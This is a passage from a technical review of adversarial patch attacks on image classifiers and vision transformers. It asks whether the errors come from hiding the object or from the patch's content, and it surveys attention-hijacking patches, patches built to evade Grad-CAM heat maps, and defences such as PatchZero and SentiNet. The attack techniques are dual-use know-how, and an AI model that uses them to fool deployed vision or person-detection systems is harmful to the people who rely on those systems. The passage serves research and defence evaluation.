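Another result from Bai and colleagues suggests that covering part of the image isn't essential to the gain. MixUp blends two whole photographs transparently, so it hides no region completely, yet it raised accuracy under attack from 19.7% to 31.5%. Erasing parts of the training images without changing the labels would test occlusion better, because it would teach the network about missing evidence without giving it pieces of another class. Bai and colleagues didn't include this kind of erasing in their training.

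### Vision transformers tolerate missing parts but not optimised patches

Vision transformers allow a stronger test because they can often classify an object when parts of it are hidden. When Naseer and colleagues blacked out a random half of the grid squares in ImageNet photographs, DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 70%, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%. Some of that gap comes from the effect of the black squares themselves on the ResNet, as the work on missingness bias showed, and some from differences in training. But DeiT-S still doesn't need to see the whole object to classify most of the photographs correctly.

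Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, removed the difference in training by using exactly the same procedure for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which are similar in size. They then altered some of the 196 squares in each test image. In one test, they applied strong natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, to random squares. In the other, they used full access to the network's weights to optimise single squares so that it would misclassify the image. The table gives the share of images each network misclassified after the change, out of those both had classified correctly before it.

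| Squares altered | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| All 196, natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

DeiT-S handled damaged squares better than ResNet-50 but adversarial squares much worse. Corrupting 96 squares misled DeiT-S on 7.4% of images, while optimising a single square misled it on 61.5%. This difference is very hard to explain by lost evidence. Natural corruption leaves some information in the squares, unlike covering them, but DeiT-S also coped with Naseer and colleagues' black squares, which left none.

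Gu and colleagues also compared patch positions. On DeiT-S, the success rate was about the same at every position, even in photographs with the object in the middle, so covering the object gave these patches little or no advantage. On ResNet-50, patches in the middle did better than patches in the corners, even when the object was in a corner. Central pixels may affect more of the network, so position alone could account for some of the advantage that patches on the object had in earlier experiments.

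Two other results seem to contradict this. Naseer and colleagues found transformers *more* resistant to patches than a convolutional network, and in Bai and colleagues' tests DeiT-S did better than a ResNet-50 with standard training. Bai and colleagues attribute that advantage to training, because it disappeared when the ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix, and they conclude that transformers are no more robust to patches. The attacks also differed. Naseer and colleagues used universal patches and Bai and colleagues used textures from a fixed dictionary, while Gu and colleagues tuned each patch to one image and one position. Gu and colleagues also aligned their patches with the transformer's grid of squares. Without that alignment, the rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still above the 30.6% for ResNet-50. Moving a finished patch by one pixel made it almost useless. *Random Position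 Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that such precise alignment is hard to achieve in real scenes. Tolerance of occlusion may therefore accompany resistance to universal and dictionary patches, but it offers little protection against patches tuned closely to the network.

How a network tolerates missing parts might also matter. Jiang, Khorram and Li, in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, distinguish two ways. A "compositional" network builds its answer from many parts, so losing some lowers its confidence only a little. A "disjunctive" network can be confident from a few parts and accepts any of several combinations. Here "compositional" describes a network's behaviour, not the special design that Cosgrove and colleagues tested. Jiang, Khorram and Li found that ordinary transformers are more compositional than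 older convolutional networks, yet DeiT-S, an ordinary transformer, did worse against Gu and colleagues' patches. One might expect the opposite, because a patch has room for only a few parts and a disjunctive network needs only a few to be confident.

### Patches optimised against attention

The likely reason for the transformers' weakness is attention, the operation by which they combine information from different parts of an image. Each layer replaces every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

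$$x'_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{ik}}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ supplies, called its value. The score $Z_{ij}$ measures how well the "query" of token $i$ matches the "key" of token $j$, both lists of numbers computed from the tokens. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for each token $i$ add up to one, so any weight one token gains is taken from the others.

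Suppose an image has 196 squares plus one extra token from which the network reads its answer, and all the scores are equal. Each token then gets a weight of about 0.5%. If a patch fills one square and raises its score by 10, the square's weight becomes $e^{10}/(e^{10}+196)$, or about 99%, leaving about 1% for the other 196 tokens combined.

In that extreme case, the patch removes the banana from the calculation without covering it, so the banana logit would drop as if the fruit were hidden. Under the definitions used so far, this is still a content effect, because a blank patch in the same place would not attract the same attention. But it doesn't depend on a learned association between a texture or colour and a class, because the patch can look like anything as long as its key matches most of the queries.

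Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, made patches that exploit this. They found that ordinary gradient attacks mostly fail to do so, because small changes to a softmax's input hardly affect its output when that output is close to 0 or 1. The gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. They therefore optimised the patch to raise the pre-softmax scores $Z_{ij}$ directly. Patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced some vision transformers' ImageNet accuracy to as low as 0%.

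Training seems to create much of this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues measured how strongly the matrix that compares queries and keys can amplify its input. The larger the amplification, the more a small change to one token can alter the attention scores. In the first layer of one transformer, the largest amplification was 0.8 before training and 61 afterwards.

Gu and colleagues tested the role of attention by dividing all the attention scores by a number greater than one, which spreads the weights more evenly. In the example above, dividing by 2 reduces the patch's weight from 99% to 43%. The change made transformers more resistant to patches and rarely reduced their accuracy on ordinary images. MLP-Mixer, a network that also divides the image into squares but has no attention, was fooled by a single adversarial square on 31.4% of images, close to the figure for ResNet-50. Both results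 support the idea that attention causes the additional vulnerability.

The patches don't usually seem to capture all the attention. Gu and colleagues also measured how sensitive the output was to each pixel, a rough indication of what the network relied on. On DeiT-S, a patch covering 0.5% of the image accounted for 2% of the total sensitivity. This was four times its share of the area, but the rest of the image still accounted for 98%. The patch may also mislead the network through the values it supplies.

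Recent work has not closed the gap between robustness to occlusion and robustness to adversarial patches. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence for transformers, still describes patches as hijacking attention. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) adds a filter to a transformer to suppress corrupted regions. The model classified 79.8% of unpatched ImageNet images correctly, but only 46.3% when four patches each covered 1% of the image. Optimised content on 4% of the image therefore lowered its accuracy by 33.5 percentage points despite the defence, whereas DeiT-S had kept 70% accuracy with half the image black.

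How well a transformer resists patches also depends on its training. Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, used techniques developed for convolutional networks to attack four transformers that decide whether an image shows a person. Success rates ranged from 40.0% to 99.97%, with 65.2% for DINOv3, the newest of the four. Two of the models share a basic design and differ mainly in the images used for their initial training, yet the attack succeeded 40.0% of the time on one and 66.4% on the other.

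## Covering the patch and tracing its effect inside the network

An experimenter can also try to undo a successful attack. The simplest way is to cover the adversarial patch with a blank one at least as large. This reversal test removes the patch's content while hiding at least as much of the object as before. If the network then gives the right answer, covering those pixels was not enough to cause the error.

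Covering the adversarial patch with a blank one of exactly the same size produces the image $x_r$ from the earlier decomposition, so the reversal test measures the content effect in the opposite order. A larger blank patch makes the test stricter because the network has to recover with less of the object visible.

If the correct classification returns when the patch is painted over, the patch's content was necessary for the error, but covering the object may still have contributed. In the invented banana example, painting the adversarial patch grey lowers the margin from +5 to −1. The network classifies the image as "banana" again, although hiding the fruit still accounts for 4 of the 10 points by which the adversarial patch raised the margin. A failure to recover is also ambiguous, because the colour of the blank patch can itself affect the classification.

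### Defences that cover the patch

Engineers have run this test many times without meaning to, because covering a patch is an obvious defence. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *PatchZero*, trained a network to find adversarial pixels and repaint them in the mean colour of the dataset. To measure the best this defence could do, they also repainted the patch using its known location. They left the classifier or detector unchanged. The table shows accuracy for the two classification tasks and average precision for the detector. The ranges cover different attack algorithms.

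| Task | Patch size | No patch | Adversarial patch | Patch painted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 2% | 81.6% | 9.4–49.6% | 81.3–81.4% |
| Aerial and satellite scenes (RESISC-45) | 9% | 92.9% | 1.7–3.0% | 87.2–87.8% |
| Object detection (PASCAL VOC) | – | 49.2% | 6.5% | 43.0% |

On ImageNet, covering 2% of the image lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, while the content of the strongest patches lowered it by another 72. Covering mattered more in the other two tasks. It lowered accuracy by five to six points on the aerial scenes and accounted for about a seventh of the detector's drop in performance.

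In the classification tests, these patches were placed at random and often missed the object, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that search for the most harmful position. PatchAttack's grey rectangles reduced accuracy to zero in such a search, so many of the errors caused by its textured patches might remain if those patches were painted grey.

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence for when the patch's location is unknown. It slides a 7-by-7-pixel mask across the image one pixel at a time and classifies the image at each position, which gives 484 predictions for a 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digit. Nine neighbouring mask positions completely hide a 5-by-5-pixel patch, so it can't influence those predictions. If those nine agree on one class and another block of nine agrees on a different class, the defence raises an alarm. In one example,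 a patch made the network classify a 1 as a 2. The prediction returned to 1 at all nine positions, and also in a ring around them where the mask hid only part of the patch.

McCoyd and colleagues report certified accuracy rather than how often the right answer returned on attacked images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the defence classifies correctly and on which no patch of up to 5 by 5 pixels could cause an undetected error. An image counts only if the right class stays in the lead wherever the mask goes, on average over neighbouring positions. Certified accuracy therefore measures how well the network tolerates a blank patch, and computing it requires no attack. It reached 94.9% for digits, 84.3% for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 77.6% for CIFAR-10.

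McCoyd and colleagues also attacked the digit and clothing networks without the voting step. When the attacker could choose where to place the patch, a 5 by 5 patch made the network assign half of 300 clothing pictures to a class it had ranked among the least likely. Since only about 16% of clothing pictures fail certification, at least roughly a third must have withstood a larger blank square in any position but still been vulnerable to a smaller adversarial patch. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different sets of pictures, but it is good evidence that covering part of the picture was not enough to cause those errors.

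However, this applies only to networks with special training. McCoyd and colleagues trained theirs on images with random squares missing and found the defence "extremely ineffective" without that training. Missingness bias may keep an ordinary network from returning to the right answer even when the patch is covered.

Bunzel and Gelbing (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Robustness against Occlusion*, used occluders of several sizes and colours to cover patches made against object detectors. They conclude that digital occlusion neutralises a patch once someone has located it. Occlusion also produced fewer false detections than inpainting with a diffusion model, which can draw objects that were never there. This is a reason to prefer a plain cover for a reversal test, despite its defects.

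### Moving the patch to other pictures

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) combines a blank control with a test of whether a region's content has the same effect on other images. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influenced the network's answer, pastes that region onto 100 other images and counts how many of them then get the same answer. It repeats the test with noise in place of the region's content, to measure errors caused "simply by occluding the original object". A region looks adversarial if it changes many answers while noise in the same place leaves the network confident.

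They applied this to the toaster patch by Brown and colleagues, covering about a quarter of the image. The patch fooled VGG16 on 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet flagged 333 of those. This suggests that covering the object alone rarely explained the errors, even with such a large patch. But the evidence is indirect, because SentiNet records the network's confidence under noise without checking whether its answer is right.

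Chou and colleagues also filmed a banana with and without the printed patch beside it, in various positions. VGG16 correctly classified all 610 frames without the patch and misclassified all 541 frames with it. The original banana demonstration can therefore be repeated, but this video also lacks a blank sticker for comparison.

### The salience hypothesis

If the patch's content is necessary, the next question is how it overrides the object. In 2017, Brown and colleagues proposed an explanation that they believed but did not test. A photograph may contain several things, but ImageNet counts only one label as correct. In their view, a network therefore has to learn which item is most salient, and a patch exploits this by being much more salient than any real object.

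They predicted from this that, because an object detector labels each object separately, a toaster patch should make it report a toaster at the patch without affecting detection elsewhere in the image. The corner patch that Saha and colleagues tested did impair detection elsewhere, but they had optimised it to do that. Their result therefore shows that patches can have distant effects, but not that an ordinary toaster patch does.

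Karmon and colleagues tested the salience hypothesis by repairing patched images. They computed the gradient of the source class's score with respect to every pixel, changed the whole image slightly in that direction, and repeated this until the network again predicted the source class. They then added up the absolute changes at each pixel. In a second version, they moved the image away from the target class instead.

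When a patch made the network classify a killer whale as a baseball, many of the repair's changes fell inside the patch, but many others accentuated the whale's body. When a sports car was classified as an iPod, the repair changed the front of the car and its surroundings and left the patch almost untouched. Karmon and colleagues then took 2,800 images with a universal patch in the bottom-right corner and looked for the 42 by 42 pixel window that changed most in each.

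| Pixel values in the patch | Direction of repair | Overlap, by largest single change | Overlap, by total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Towards source | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Unrestricted | Away from target | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid | Towards source | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid | Away from target | 0.7% | 5.2% |

The table shows how often that window overlapped the patch at all. A window placed at random in a 299 by 299 pixel image would overlap the corner patch about 2.7% of the time, so most of these rates are below chance. Karmon and colleagues conclude that the patch is not particularly salient to the network.

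### Why a small gradient does not clear the patch

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a gradient shows where a small change would help, which may not be where the error came from. Strengthening the whale's features can raise the source logit above the target's even if the patch caused the error and stays unchanged.

The effect of the patch's content depends on the gradient along the whole way from the blank patch to the adversarial one:

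$$m(x_p) - m(x_r) = \int_0^1 \nabla m\big(x_r + t\,(x_p - x_r)\big) \cdot (x_p - x_r)\; dt$$

Here $t$ runs from 0, the blank patch, to 1, the adversarial patch. The difference $x_p - x_r$ is zero outside the patch, so the entire content effect comes from the patch's pixels. The repair begins at $t = 1$, where the gradient may be small. Suppose the patch adds 6 points to the margin at full strength and 5.9 at half strength. Small changes to the patch near full strength then barely affect the margin, but removing it takes away all 6 points.

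Optimisation tends to produce this situation because it keeps changing the patch as long as small changes still raise the margin. Karmon and colleagues stopped once the target had stayed at or above 90% confidence for 30 consecutive steps, so their patches may not have been fully optimised.

Their test does count against a version of the salience hypothesis in which the network is most *sensitive* to the patch. But Brown and colleagues' claim is more naturally read as being about how strongly the patch drives the output, which covering the patch would test directly.

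### Heat maps that miss the patch

Grad-CAM might seem a better way to locate the cause, because it combines gradients with the features that are actually present. If $A_{k,i}$ is the activation of feature $k$ at position $i$ in a chosen layer, the heat map for the target class is

$$G_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A_{k,i}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \frac{\partial z_{\text{target}}}{\partial A_{k,i}}$$

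where $Z$ is a constant. A position scores highly if it contains features that, averaged over all positions, raise the target logit. On ordinary patches this usually works well. When Chou and colleagues put two toaster patches in an image, the heat map located both of them 97.4% of the time.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, showed that an attacker can prevent this. They placed a patch covering 8.2% of the image in a top corner, away from the main object in most photographs, and chose target classes at random. They optimised the patch to raise the target class's probability while keeping heatmap values low at the patch.

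| Network | Ordinary patch: reached target | Heat on the patch | Hidden patch: reached target | Heat on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

An even heat map would put 8.2% of its heat on the patch, so the hidden patches received no more heat than expected for their area. Each image differed from the original photograph only in the patch, and the target class was random, so the patch must have caused nearly all of these errors.

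Some patches barely show up on a heat map even though they weren't designed to avoid it. Subramanya and colleagues made ordinary universal patches for a network that recognises 20 kinds of object. The "bus" patch made the network predict its target on 92.6% of images while its area held 0.0% of the heat, and the "potted plant" patch did so on 98.7% with 1.1%. A heat map that doesn't highlight the patch is therefore not evidence that the error was caused by the object's absence rather than the patch's content.

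Chou and colleagues viewed Grad-CAM more favourably. As they adjusted a toaster patch to shrink its heat map, its success rate fell, which they took as a sign that the heat map captures something the attack depends on. Subramanya and colleagues also found some trade-off between hiding a patch from the heat map and keeping it effective, but it was often small. For 17 of the 20 classes, their hidden universal patches still produced the target class on more than 90% of images.

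The structure of ResNet-34 suggests why the heat map can miss the patch's influence. Like Inception v3, this network averages its last features over all positions, so the gradient of the target logit is the same at each one. At that layer, $G_i$ is proportional to the local score $w_{\text{target}} \cdot h_i$ from the earlier formula, with negative values set to zero. If Subramanya and colleagues used that layer, low heat at the patch means that most of the target's evidence lay at other positions, where the patch had produced it through the network's wide receptive fields. The heat map would then correctly show where the evidence was in that layer, but it would be misleading as a guide to which pixels had produced it.

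They also tried a method that slides a small black box over the image and records how far the target's score drops. Positions over the patch accounted for 80.4% of the total drop with ordinary patches and 31.6% with hidden ones. They describe the hidden patches as hidden from this method too, but 31.6% is almost four times the patch's share of the area. A small box also leaves most of the patch visible, which may be enough to sustain the error. A box as large as the patch would turn the method into a reversal test.

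### Measuring the activations

Researchers can avoid gradients altogether by comparing the network's features with and without the patch. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, did this for ResNet-50 and patches made with Karmon and colleagues' method, placed at random and covering 5% of the image. They measured the largest change in the features at any position, relative to the average size of the features in the unpatched image:

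$$R = \frac{\max_i \|h_i(x_p) - h_i(x)\|}{\operatorname{mean}_i \|h_i(x)\|}$$

The double bars stand for the length of the feature vector. The comparison between layers used the change at the patch's centre instead of the maximum. The average ratio was 1.05 at the end of the network's first group of layers, then 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 at the ends of the next three.

Deleting features could by itself produce a ratio of about 1, because replacing an average list of features with zeros changes it by its own length. The ratio in the early layers is therefore compatible with removal alone. In the last layer, the patch must have added something. If the original features there had average length, the new ones were at least 2.39 times as long.

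This supports the salience hypothesis in that patches produce unusually strong features. It doesn't show that the features favour the target, because that depends on the direction of the feature vectors as well as their length. There is no blank patch for comparison here either, and some plain squares might also produce strong features.

Yu and colleagues then limited the length of the feature vector at each position to a fixed multiple of the average, and report that this made several networks more resistant to patches. They took the same approach in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (2025). The patch still covers the same part of the object, so any gain in resistance must come from changing how the network processes what is visible.

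Strong features can also work by lowering the true class's logit. *PatchGuard* (2020) describes a defence for networks with small receptive fields, in which a patch can affect only a few local scores. The defence sets negative local scores to zero, because they contribute little to correct answers on ordinary images but an attacker can use them to subtract evidence from the true class.

### Separating lost evidence from added evidence

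A fuller measurement would split the content effect into a rise of the target logit and a fall of the source logit, as before, and trace each to a position. Yu and colleagues' analysis already splits a logit into the contributions of the original features and of the changes the patch makes. Replacing the unpatched image with one that has a blank patch isolates the content effect. For a network that averages its last features,

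$$m(x_p) - m(x_r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_{\text{target}} \cdot d_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_{\text{source}} \cdot d_i, \qquad d_i = h_i(x_p) - h_i(x_r)$$

An experimenter can divide each sum into positions at the patch and positions elsewhere. Take the invented patch beside the banana that raised the toaster logit by 6 and lowered the banana logit by 2. The changes might come from these positions:

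| | At the patch | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Toaster logit | +5 | +1 |
| Banana logit | 0 | −2 |

Most of the effect is then added evidence for the toaster. The banana's loss comes from outside the patch, so the patch has weakened the network's response to fruit that is still visible. If the −2 were at the patch, the patch's pattern would count directly against "banana", as in the attacks that PatchGuard defends against. Repeating the calculation with $h_i(x_r) - h_i(x)$ would show what covering removes, though the usual doubts about the blank patch would apply.

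*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) comes close to answering this question for face recognition. It projects the network's embeddings onto two dimensions and finds that patches move faces away from their original positions, towards the target, or both. The first shift could reflect lost evidence and the second added evidence, but without a blank patch for comparison, the projection can't show whether a shift comes from covering the face or from the patch's content.

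Measured activations are only correlated with the error. To test whether they cause it, researchers can copy activations from one run of a network into another. This method is called activation patching, and it is unrelated to adversarial patches. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer trained to count objects, using one image of a square and a rectangle and another of only the square. Copying the square's middle-layer activations from the run on the square-only image into the run on the two-object image changed the answer from 2 to 1, although the square looked the same in both images. By those layers, the activations at the square's position carried information about whether the rectangle was present.

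The same could happen with an adversarial patch, since its effect may start at the patch's position and spread to the object's. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that adversarial changes to a transformer's input have little effect on most tokens in the first three layers, so the choice of layer would matter.

A causal test would run the network twice on the same image, once with the adversarial patch and once with a blank patch in the same place. At each layer, the experimenter would copy the activations at the patch's position from the blank run into the adversarial run. If the output changed back to "banana", the error would still depend on the patch's position at that layer. If it changed back only after copying the activations at the banana's position, the effect would already have spread there. Copying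 in the other direction would show which activations are enough to produce "toaster" when the patch is blank. No study seems to have done this with an adversarial patch.
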